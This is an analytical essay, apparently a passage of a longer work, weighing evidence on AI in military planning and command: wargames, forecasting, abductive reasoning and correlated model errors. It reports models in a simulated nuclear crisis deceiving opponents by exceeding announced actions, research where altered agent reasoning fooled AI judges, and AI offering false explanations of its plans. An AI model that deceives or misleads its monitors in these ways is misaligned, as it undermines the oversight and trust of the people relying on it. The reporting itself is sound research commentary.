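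The models were poor at simulating different kinds of people. Describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the team did. The imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A staff that used such a model to rehearse an enemy's decisions would have seen much the same decisions whatever kind of enemy it described.

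These findings are now mostly of historical interest because all three models are obsolete. The experiment is still worth repeating with current models, since few other studies have compared so many experts with AI in the same crisis.

A newer experiment used stronger models but no people. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides did the following:

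1. They assessed the situation, their opponent and their own abilities.
2. They predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident they were.
3. They announced what they intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose from 30 options, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice had been replaced knew it was an accident.

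The models readily used nuclear weapons, with Claude crossing the 450 line in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing. The other side backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

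The models could also deceive. Claude mostly did what it announced while the stakes were low, which made it believable. When it chose options between 200 and 500 on the scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This makes it hard to argue that software can bluff only within the fixed rules of a game like Stratego, though the crisis was still a simulation.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. In one of those wins, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

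With so few games, a split as lopsided as none out of four and six out of eight would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have affected the results. Still, the possibility that deadlines changed the model's behaviour matters for testing AI agents for command. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have thought it too timid, and might have been badly surprised by how it acted in a crisis with an ultimatum.

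Payne's experiment had no human players, so its results do not show that AI is more warlike than people. The scenarios also encouraged toughness. In some of them, backing down risked losing allies around the world, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. A player trying to win territory in a simulation may also treat a nuclear weapon as an ordinary game piece, and human players might do the same. However, older evidence hints that humans would do so less. Lamparth and colleagues mention that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, the games became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons.

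The most awkward finding for the agent-based view is that the models never conceded anything. A commander sometimes has to give up a bridge to save a brigade. If an agent never considers that option, its plans may look bold and clever until retreat is the right choice. Better instructions or newer models might fix this, but researchers would have to test them.

### Forecasting what others will do

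Forecasting is one of the few fair tests of how AI handles mysteries rather than puzzles. Events eventually settle each question, and forecasters answer enough questions for their average scores to be compared. Forecasting can therefore show who judges other people best, which crisis games with no right answer cannot do.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. The forecasters were clearly ahead in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots trailed by about 20 points per question, but the gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 one 93.5% of the time.

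That is a statistical tie, but it does not prove that the teams are equal. The 93.5% implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be somewhat better, though a lead like the professionals' 20 points in 2025 is now very unlikely.

Four of the ten human professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals, so the tie depends on selecting the good bots.

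Other evidence also indicates that the gap has nearly closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August 2026 that they were now close. A bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and bots held five of the top ten places.

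So it is no longer plausible that AI cannot judge what companies, voters and governments will do. But this does not establish that it can judge what an enemy will do on a battlefield. Typical questions in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Deception matters much less for such questions than in war.

Forecasters also predict events they do not influence, while a commander's own decision changes the outcome. "Will the enemy still hold the bridge on Friday?" is a different question from "Will the enemy still hold it on Friday if the brigade crosses upstream on Thursday?" Nobody can score forecasts for the plans the commander rejected, because those plans are never carried out. A forecaster who is good at the first kind of question will probably be useful on the second, but the tournaments have not tested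 that.

### The results side by side

| Task | Opponent or comparison | Measure | Result | Sense of "beyond human limits" it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: matching weapons to targets | Air battle managers | Time, number of options, accuracy | Under ten seconds, 30 times as many options, similar accuracy | Faster |
| DASH-3: writing courses of action | Crews trained mostly for air operations, on unfamiliar problems | Time, share of plans that judges considered viable | Under a minute against 19 minutes; 97% for the best tool against 48% | Faster, and holds more information |
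| MASH: three linked planning decisions | One crew's own pace a week earlier | Tasks completed | Five or six in the time of one, by a participant's account | Faster |
| Wilcox and Metcalf: a Pacific campaign and a cyberattack | None; officers worked with the model | Observers' accounts | A flawed plan held a team back; model and students both missed Taiwan | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues: a US–China crisis | 48 teams of experts, playing separately | How often each side chose 21 actions | No significant difference on 16, 10 and 9 actions | None, as the game had no best answer |
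| Payne: nuclear crises | Other language models | Wins, escalation, deception | Skilful bluffing, frequent nuclear use, no concessions | None, as no people played |
| Wilson: forecasting public events | Ten professional forecasters | Points per question | Professionals ahead by 0.26, a statistical tie | None yet; the best bots are roughly level with professionals as a team |

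## The objection that command needs reasoning machines lack

Some opponents of AI command would not change their minds if software won every planning experiment, because they think machines reason in the wrong way. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, call it "dangerously wrong" to predict that AI will make command decisions or even assist with them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

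1. War demands decisions based on abduction.
2. Machine learning works by induction.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other.
4. Therefore more data or computing power will not produce an AI commander.

If this objection is sound, a program could beat every human staff in every exercise and still fail in a war that stopped resembling the exercises. Hunter and Bowen apply the objection to both tactical and strategic command.

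The initial idea for this objection comes from Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. According to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson holds that people somehow guess which hypotheses are plausible out of a practically infinite number. AI researchers tried to program this ability in the 1980s and 1990s, gave up, and have paid it too little attention since.

### A column that stops

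Suppose a drone shows an enemy column of 40 vehicles halting on an open road, 60 kilometres from the bridge, for no visible reason. An intelligence officer could reason about it in three ways.

Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if the slowest vehicle in a column cannot exceed 40 kilometres an hour and the bridge is more than 40 kilometres away, the whole column cannot reach it within an hour.

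Induction generalises from past cases. If 18 of the last 20 columns that halted like this moved off within an hour, this one probably will too.

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising observation to a possible explanation. If there were mines on the road ahead, the column would stop. It has stopped, so perhaps there are mines.

Abduction is the least secure of the three, because the column might instead be out of fuel, or its commander might want the drone to see it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, point out that the same inference would be a fallacy if offered as a deduction. They also distinguish weak abduction, which means proposing a plausible explanation, from strong abduction, which means picking the best of several.

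A computer can do at least some strong abduction as arithmetic, using Bayes' theorem:

P(explanation given the evidence) ∝ P(evidence if the explanation is true) × P(explanation beforehand)

Say the officer starts by giving a fuel shortage a 50% chance, mines 30% and a trick 20%. Then engineering vehicles drive to the front of the column. The officer thinks this would happen 80% of the time if there were mines, 10% if the column had run out of fuel, and 20% if it were a trick. Multiplying the two numbers for each explanation and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives mines 73%, a fuel shortage 15% and a trick 12%.

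Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the best explanation always amounts to a calculation like this. Even if it does, the formula can only compare explanations that somebody has listed. If the column stopped because its officers had heard a rumour of a ceasefire, and nobody thought of that, the calculation would leave it out. Hunter and Bowen's third premise is most convincing in cases like this, where the cause is new and so could not appear in a record of past halts. For ordinary halts, a good enough record of earlier causes could replace most of the guesswork.

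### Does command always need abduction?

Much of a commander's work, such as deciding how much fuel each battalion gets, needs no abduction. A commander may not even need to know why an enemy column has halted. If shelling it is the right decision whether it has run into mines or run out of fuel, the commander can give the order without knowing which. But the reason matters if the column may be bait to make the brigade's guns fire and reveal their positions.

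Pfaff's account is almost the reverse of Hunter and Bowen's. According to Pfaff, targeting staffs without AI have relied almost entirely on induction and deduction. For example, an observer reports muzzle flashes, other sensors add to the evidence, and the staff conclude that an enemy battery is at a certain spot. Doctrine requires them to disrupt enemy artillery to keep their own forces moving, so the commander orders a strike.

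Pfaff thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction. In the example of the armoured vehicles in the valley, software sought evidence for each explanation the soldiers had suggested. With the same help, a staff puzzled by the halted column might test five explanations in the time it once needed for one. Pfaff also expects some systems to propose explanations themselves.

Hunter and Bowen could accept that most command decisions need no abduction. They need only claim that some do, and that a commander who cannot handle those will fail when it matters most. This is very plausible, but it would rule out only an AI commander, not an AI staff officer that helps people find explanations, or an AI subordinate with a task narrow enough that surprises can go back to a person.

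### How a machine learns and how it reasons

The premise that machine learning works by induction fairly describes training. A language model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well, which is a way of generalising from examples. But it does not follow that the trained model can only generalise from examples. Children learn long division largely from worked examples, but afterwards they carry out the division itself rather than generalise from those examples. Finding out what kinds of reasoning a system can do requires testing it.

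AI systems have now passed one such test. A valid proof is a deduction whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that systems built by machine learning can produce deductions. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is harder to classify, but the model could not have found it by generalising from earlier counterexamples, because there were none.

Floridi and colleagues, writing before these results, argue that language models generate text from learned associations and only appear to do abduction, because people put their own reasoning into the training texts. When a model beats people at a reasoning task, they suspect that its training data included many similar examples, and they expect its apparent reasoning to break down on truly novel problems. That explanation does not work for a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find since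 1939. The model's answer consists of ordinary algebra, so it could be called a recombination of old patterns. But so could most human discoveries, so "recombining" no longer describes a limit.

The best reply is that the model had two advantages a commander lacks. Somebody had already posed the question, and anyone could check the answer. The model could make any number of bad guesses without doing harm. On a battlefield, someone first has to notice that the halted column, one of hundreds of things on the screen, needs explaining. A commander who then guesses wrong may not find out until a battalion is lost. Floridi and colleagues similarly say that language models propose explanations but do not test them against reality unless someone connects the models to other systems.

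This is a serious reason not to infer skill in command from skill in mathematics. But it differs from Hunter and Bowen's objection because it concerns missing feedback rather than a missing kind of reasoning, and people lack that feedback too. Pfaff compares the commander to Sherlock Holmes, who can be sure of a solution only if the suspect confesses. A commander learns only afterwards whether acting on an explanation achieved the goal. People also fail to notice what needs explaining, as the officers did when they and their software both overlooked Taiwan. So defenders of human command still need evidence that people cope better than machines without a set question and a way to check the answer.

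Hunter and Bowen also raise the problem of undecidability, which they regard as the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no computer program could give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain such problems, and war is far less orderly than a card game.

However, people play *Magic* well without working out every possible position, and a program could too. Undecidability rules out a method that never fails, but human commanders have never had such a method either. Nobody has shown that people can solve cases that no program can solve, or that such cases come up in battle.

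War Room, the online journal of the U.S. Army War College, published the opposite view in 2025, that the human mind is "made of meat", not magic, so researchers should assume that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. This is a good reason to doubt that abduction will always be beyond machines, but Hunter and Bowen's conclusion is about present methods, and the argument does not show that those are enough. Their 2023 claim that general AI existed only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it is much harder to defend now.

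### Testing models on abduction

Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) measured abduction directly in *AbductionBench*, giving eight language models 27 sets of problems, from everyday stories to medical diagnosis and failures in computer systems. On one set of short stories, the models averaged 84.5% accuracy when choosing from a list of explanations, but 38.2% when writing their own.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference. A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and another model marked the written explanations against a reference answer, so a good but different explanation could have counted as wrong. Still, the result fits Larson's view that forming the hypothesis is the hard part. Floridi and colleagues think models are better at proposing explanations than at checking them, so the critics disagree about which half of abduction is missing in machines.

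The problem closest to military intelligence was naming the group behind a cyberattack. The evidence arrived a few items at a time over four to six turns, and the model gave its best answer after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the answer never changed. The published scores imply that the first answer was wrong in 326 runs and that the final answer was right in only seven of those. An intelligence officer could not rely on software that decided the cause was a fuel shortage and kept that answer while engineers cleared mines from the road.

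The models were also poor at deciding what to find out next. In problems where they could choose their own questions or tests, the share of relevant choices fell as they went on, from 52% to 25% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, partly because the harder cases lasted longer. A headquarters with the same weakness would send more of its later patrols to places that could not settle the question.

These results do not show what the best models can do, because Salimi and colleagues used smaller or cheaper ones and, in the problems that ran over several turns, switched off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum. They ran each of those problems only once per model. They also did not give the problems to people, who often cling to a first explanation too.

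*AbductionBench* therefore gives a commander good reasons to test a system before relying on its explanations, but it does not support the claim that computing power cannot help. Among Qwen models, the average score for direct answers rose from 25.4% for the smallest to 51.1% for the largest. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (April 2026) describes abduction in language models as still "at an early stage". If so, the ability is weak but may improve, whereas Hunter and Bowen's argument holds only if machine learning can never supply it.

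### Why a better forecast does not settle the choice

Jon Lindsay's argument that better prediction increases the need for human judgement would hold even if machines became excellent at abduction. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) base it on the economic principle that when something gets cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, increases the demand for butter. People use prediction with good data and judgement, which are often scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important.

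They use "prediction" and "judgement" in a technical sense. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting tomorrow's battle. An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), defines judgement as specifying payoffs, or saying how good or bad each outcome would be. For a commander, this includes objectives and limits, such as rules of engagement.

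Goldfarb had already worked on the underlying model with two other economists. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) describes a choice between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the circumstances. The decision-maker has to put effort into working out the payoffs.

The river crossing can be put in this form. The brigade can shell the town on the far bank and try to take the bridge tonight, or it can spare the town and stay where it is. Let *p* be the chance that the attack takes the bridge, *B* the value of having the bridge, and *T* the harm to the town, which is certain once the shelling starts. If staying put counts as zero, the attack is worth making only if:

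*p* × *B* > *T*

Suppose the staff first estimate a 70% chance of success, and better software then shows that it is 90%. The attack is worth making at 70% if the bridge is worth more than 1.43 times the harm to the town, and at 90% if it is worth more than 1.11 times. So the better forecast changes the decision only for a commander whose valuation lies between those two figures. A commander who values the bridge at twice the harm would attack either way, and one who values it at half the harm would refuse even if success were certain. The law may also forbid the shelling regardless of this calculation.

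A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine makes a similar point. Software identifies a swarm of enemy drones in Europe with 98.7% confidence and recommends lethal fire. The officer in charge hesitates because firing could start a wider war. She tries to have someone confirm the drones by eye, but the enemy is jamming the radios. Visual confirmation would resolve the remaining 1.3% of doubt, but she would still have to decide whether stopping the drones was worth the risk of war.

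Goldfarb and Lindsay do not say that every decision needs a person. They expect the best division of work to depend on the data and on how hard it is to say what matters:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

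The strike on the school in Minab used outdated targeting data, so it resembles the case of clear judgement and poor data, except that people also approved the strike.

The argument has a gap, because judgement can become more valuable without people being the only ones who can supply it. Its higher value also gives someone a good reason to build a machine that supplies it. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can sometimes specify their judgement in advance, so that a machine can apply one human decision to many cases. A later paper on the same economic model, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Prediction Judgment and Complexity*, adds that in complex situations the effect of better prediction depends greatly on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Better prediction could therefore make people in war either more or less important, depending on how much of their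 judgement they can write down or a machine can learn.

### Could a machine learn what a commander wants?

Georgia Tech (2022), in an account of Goldfarb and Lindsay's work, quotes the question of when armies will automate judgement, now that they have automated much of their action, data collection and prediction.

In simple cases, a program could learn a commander's preferences by asking questions. Would you take the bridge if the attack were certain to succeed but killed ten people in the town? What if it killed 20, or 30? If the commander stops saying yes at 25, the program can infer that the bridge is worth 25 deaths to this commander. For an attack with an 80% chance of success, it would then set the limit at 20 deaths, and it could apply that limit while the commander slept. Companies already use this general method when they train language models partly on people's choices between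 answers.

A program could also learn from commanders' past decisions, but some of those were mistakes made when they were tired or angry, which they would not want it to copy. It would still have to know whose preferences count. The brigade commander may care most about the brigade, the government about its allies, and the allies about a town full of their own citizens. If they disagree, more data about each of them will not show whose view should prevail. Armies settle such disagreements through a chain of command, which people had to set up.

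*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz to argue that AI cannot replace people in command. Some of its points apply to people as much as to machines, since chance and friction (the countless small things that go wrong in war) ruin human plans too. They count against AI only if people handle them better, which again needs evidence.

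Clausewitz's point that the enemy reacts supports the argument better, because an enemy can exploit a fixed rule. If the enemy learns that the program rules out any attack that would cause more than 25 deaths, it can put its guns where shelling them would kill 26. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect a clever enemy to change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it, and to attack judgement through disinformation and moral controversy. A human commander with a known limit would have the same weakness, but might notice the pattern and ask the government whether the limit still made sense. A program could also refer the question to the government if its designers had specified when it should do so.

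Political purpose is a harder problem. Wars serve political aims, and Johnson stresses that fighting changes those aims. Say the enemy offers peace talks on Thursday morning. The bridge may now matter less and the town much more, because pictures of dead civilians could end the talks. A program that had perfectly learned the commander's preferences on Wednesday would now be wrong. A good model might make a good guess at how the government's priorities had changed, but if ministers have not yet decided what they want from the talks, there is no preference for it to learn.

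Even a perfect guess at what the government wants would not be a decision by the government. Someone married for 30 years may know exactly how their spouse will vote, but is still not allowed to cast the vote for them. Even if machines became very good at learning preferences, people would still have to set the aims of the war, change them and settle disagreements about them.

That could leave much less for people to do than Goldfarb and Lindsay expect. They predict that even junior soldiers will need more judgement, because they will have to interpret AI predictions in politically sensitive places. But they also say that specifying judgement in advance encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. If machines could learn that judgement, ministers and a few senior officers might set the priorities while software applied them everywhere else. One argument in a 2023 debate in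 Military Strategy Magazine is that AI will not change the nature of war, partly because people will always have a choice about its course. Even if so, people could choose to make very few of the decisions themselves.

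## Acting on a plan nobody can explain

Even if an AI had an exact description of what a commander wanted, it might recommend a plan that made no sense to anyone on the staff. Hill and Blair expect this to become a serious problem for generals. They think advanced AI will find far better strategies than people can in some complex domains, because it detects patterns in vast amounts of data and can learn by playing against itself. The more original a strategy is, they argue, the less people will understand it. The AI may offer an explanation, but this could be a comforting story that has little to do with how it reached the plan. Commanders will therefore have to act on advice they don't understand, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

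Hill and Blair forecast that AI will find better strategies, and they support this mainly with examples from Go, chess and StarCraft II. They also suggest that AI could learn from millions of past wargames. An army could get that many only by simulating them, so the AI would also learn the simulator's errors. Even if the forecast is right, the rest of the argument depends on whether better plans must be harder to understand.

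### Surprising plans that are easy to check

Hill and Blair's main example is AlphaGo's move 37, which professionals later learned from. A plan can be hard to think of but easy to understand once someone has found it. Original results in mathematics also vary in how easy they are to understand. Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, but the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis is so far unreadable.

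Suppose software recommends that the brigade cross a marsh upstream instead of using the bridge. Every map marks the marsh as impassable, but a fortnight of hard frost has frozen it solid. No officer had considered this route, though a patrol can test the ice in an hour. If the software had instead recommended the marsh because of 400 weak signals in the enemy's radio traffic, none of which meant much alone, a patrol could not check that reason by inspecting the ground.

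Hill and Blair claim only that originality reduces "immediate" comprehensibility. This is true almost by definition, since a plan that made sense at once would hardly be surprising. But the word "immediate" means that the problem depends on how long officers have to study the plan, and they may have months to prepare a campaign.

A better reason to expect obscure plans is that people have probably already found many of the good strategies that are easy to understand, so obscure ones may make up much of what is left for a machine to discover. This seems more likely in Go, whose rules stay the same, than in war, where a new weapon or a hard frost can create a simple opportunity that nobody has noticed.

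### How the machine got there and why the plan should work

Hill and Blair compare a machine's explanations to the story parents tell their children about Santa Claus bringing the presents, which is satisfying but false. They add that even an accurate explanation may be impossible to verify during a battle.

They worry mostly about explanations of how the machine reached its answer. A commander has more use for reasons the plan should work, and can often check those separately, just as the child could test the Santa Claus story by staying awake on Christmas Eve. If the marsh is frozen, that is a good reason to cross it, even if the software came up with the reason after choosing the plan.

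A false explanation can still do harm by making people stop checking. Richard and colleagues cite research on AI models that judge the work of AI agents. When researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Officers might be harder to mislead than these models, but they still have good reason to check a plan's claims about the world before reading the argument for it.

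Some explanations are also the wrong kind for a military decision. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that tracing a recommendation back to its data is necessary but not enough, because knowing which data weighed most does not show whether the action is justified. That is even harder to judge when nobody can explain the plan. If the plan includes shelling a farm, and nobody knows what the shelling is for, the commander cannot judge whether it is worth the deaths of the people living there. A high chance of winning would not settle the question, because the campaign might go just as well without the shelling.

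Commanders also have more choices than obeying or refusing. They can ask for the best plan that the staff can follow and see how much worse it is. Say the software gives its unexplained plan a 75% chance of success and the clearer plan 65%, and the staff have checked the figure for the clearer plan. If the software has misunderstood the situation, the unexplained plan has only a 20% chance. Let *q* be the commander's confidence that the software has understood it. The unexplained plan is better only if:

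0.75*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.65

The commander would need to be about 82% sure of the software. Less confidence would be enough if the gap between the plans were larger, and the gamble might be sensible in a desperate position.

### What Sherman knew about Grant

Hill and Blair's historical model is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory without a protected supply line and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate, William Tecumseh Sherman, thought Grant was putting himself in a position that an enemy "would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to get him into. Sherman followed his orders anyway, and Grant captured the city.

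Sherman understood the plan, though. He thought Grant had underestimated the danger that the army would be cut off. So the story is about trusting someone else's judgement over one's own, and it offers little guidance on a plan whose logic nobody can follow.

Vicksburg is also a case where the bold plan worked. An officer who had learned from it to trust a bold superior would also have gone along with Mutaguchi Renya, the Japanese general who invaded India from Burma in 1944 with about three weeks' supplies, intending to live off captured British stores. Officers under him warned that the army would run out of food. It did, and tens of thousands of his soldiers died, many from hunger and disease.

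Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans that experienced subordinates thought reckless would work. The figure is hypothetical, since nobody has a full count of such plans. Suppose also that an AI adviser recommends 90% of the plans that would work and 20% of those that would fail. It would then recommend 18 good plans and 16 bad ones. A commander who carried out only the recommended plans would succeed 53% of the time, which is much better than the 20% from carrying out all 100 but not enough to justify blind trust.

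Hill and Blair recognise that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, and they say that armies trust those who earn it through results. Sherman had fought under Grant at Shiloh the year before and could argue with him. To earn similar trust, an AI would need a record with enough cases in which the staff confidently expected failure and the plan worked. A long run of successes with plans that everyone liked would be little evidence for the rare plan that everyone thinks is doomed.

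If the software had been right about all ten such plans, the army could be 95% confident only that its success rate on them was above 74%. To be equally confident of a rate above 90%, the army would need to see about 30 successes out of 30. The record would also have to include every failure and come from contests against people trying to deceive the software.

War could hardly provide such a record, because nobody carries out the plans that commanders reject. Exercises could, if the organisers made teams carry out plans they disliked. But while Sherman could judge Grant in 1863 by what he had known of him in 1862, a company may replace its model several times before an army has run 30 exercises, so the record may not apply to the model in use.

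### When three machines agree

Hill and Blair propose relying on agreement between AIs when nobody can explain a plan. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. Similarly, an army would give the same problem to several independently developed AIs. If they gave much the same answer, it would go to the commander as a recommendation. If they differed, people would look for the cause, such as faulty data or a hidden bias. Hill and Blair call the first case "calibration by consensus" and the second "calibration by disagreement".

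The mathematics behind this is encouraging if the machines make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are two options, one of which is right, and three models each choose correctly 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98.5%

Now suppose that a shared flaw misleads all three models in 10% of cases. Perhaps they all learned from the same outdated manual. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, so outside those cases it must be right eight times out of nine. The calculation becomes:

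- All three right: 0.9 × (8/9)³ ≈ 0.632
- All three wrong: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101
- Right when they agree: 0.632 / (0.632 + 0.101) ≈ 86%

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Independent errors | Shared flaw in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 520 | 733 |
| They agree and are wrong | 8 | 101 |
| People have to step in | 480 | 267 |

When the models share the flaw, they agree more often, so the system would seem to work better. It would call on people far less often but let through about 13 times as many mistakes.

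Adding more models would not help. If five models of the same kind made independent errors, their unanimous answers would be right 99.9% of the time, but with the shared flaw they would be right only 83% of the time. Five models are less likely than three to all avoid ordinary mistakes, but the flaw still misleads all five at once.

Cross-checking artillery calculations has the same weakness. Two crews who calculate separately will catch each other's arithmetic mistakes, but if both start from the same wrong map reference, their answers will match and the shells will land in the wrong place. The comparison with adjusting fire is weaker still, because a gunner corrects the aim after seeing where a shell lands. Disagreement between two programs shows only that at least one has made a mistake or that the question has no clear answer.

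### How often models share mistakes

Different language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

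In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

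Adding more similar models could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 votes. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If their errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been right. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common one among 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the panel was also worth only about 2.5 votes on a test of abduction, which asked the models to choose the better explanation for a short story.

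The shared flaw in the three-model example amounts to a correlation of 0.44. This is realistic, since Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 for 15 recent models on two sets of questions. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together, so an army would have to measure joint failure directly.

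Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). At least one model got each of 79 science questions right when given a list of possible answers, but every model failed on ten of those questions without the list. Writing a plan is more like answering without a list. However, models that all fail may give different wrong answers, in which case Hill and Blair's disagreement gate would catch the problem.

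Forecasting is closer to a commander's work than grammar or maths. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison may not be quite fair, and GPT-4o is now old. Still, with errors this closely correlated, a commander would learn little more from three forecasts than from one.

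The best evidence for Hill and Blair comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of 500 competition problems. On 30 harder problems, the answer most models agreed on was right 57% of the time, while the most common answer from repeated attempts by one model was right 37% of the time. Consulting different models therefore helps, at least when their wrong answers tend to differ, but they may all choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

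### Would more variety fix it?

An army might try to buy its models from different companies. Richard and colleagues support this, because forces that build everything on one or two models could see them all fail at once for the same reason. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the gain may be small. If two models each accept a share *p* of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

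both accept a false claim = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term counts errors that coincide by chance, and using more varied models does not reduce it. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a drop in correlation of the same size when they paired models from different families and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. They tested only models with downloadable weights, but the formula applies to any pair. Choosing more accurate models may reduce shared errors more than choosing more varied ones.

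They also suggest a check that works without knowing the right answer, which is to ask both models whether the enemy's reserves can reach the bridge by noon and then, separately, whether they cannot. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check finds nothing if both confidently give the same consistent but wrong answer. In their tests of written answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data.

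Another option is to challenge the consensus. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small model answered medical exam questions eight times each, and 13.4% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then had it look for evidence against each unanimous answer and try again. It changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. This is useful, and staffs already do something similar when they appoint an officer to argue the enemy's side. But most of the wrong answers did not change, and eight attempts by one model are less varied than the panel Hill and Blair propose.

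### What a consensus would throw away

The remedy also fits badly with the reason for wanting AI strategists. Hill and Blair want exceptionally original plans, but the more original a plan is, the less likely several machines are to arrive at it separately. A rule that only agreed plans may go ahead would therefore tend to reject unusual plans, whether brilliant or foolish. Grant's army would not have moved if he had needed Sherman to reach the same plan independently.

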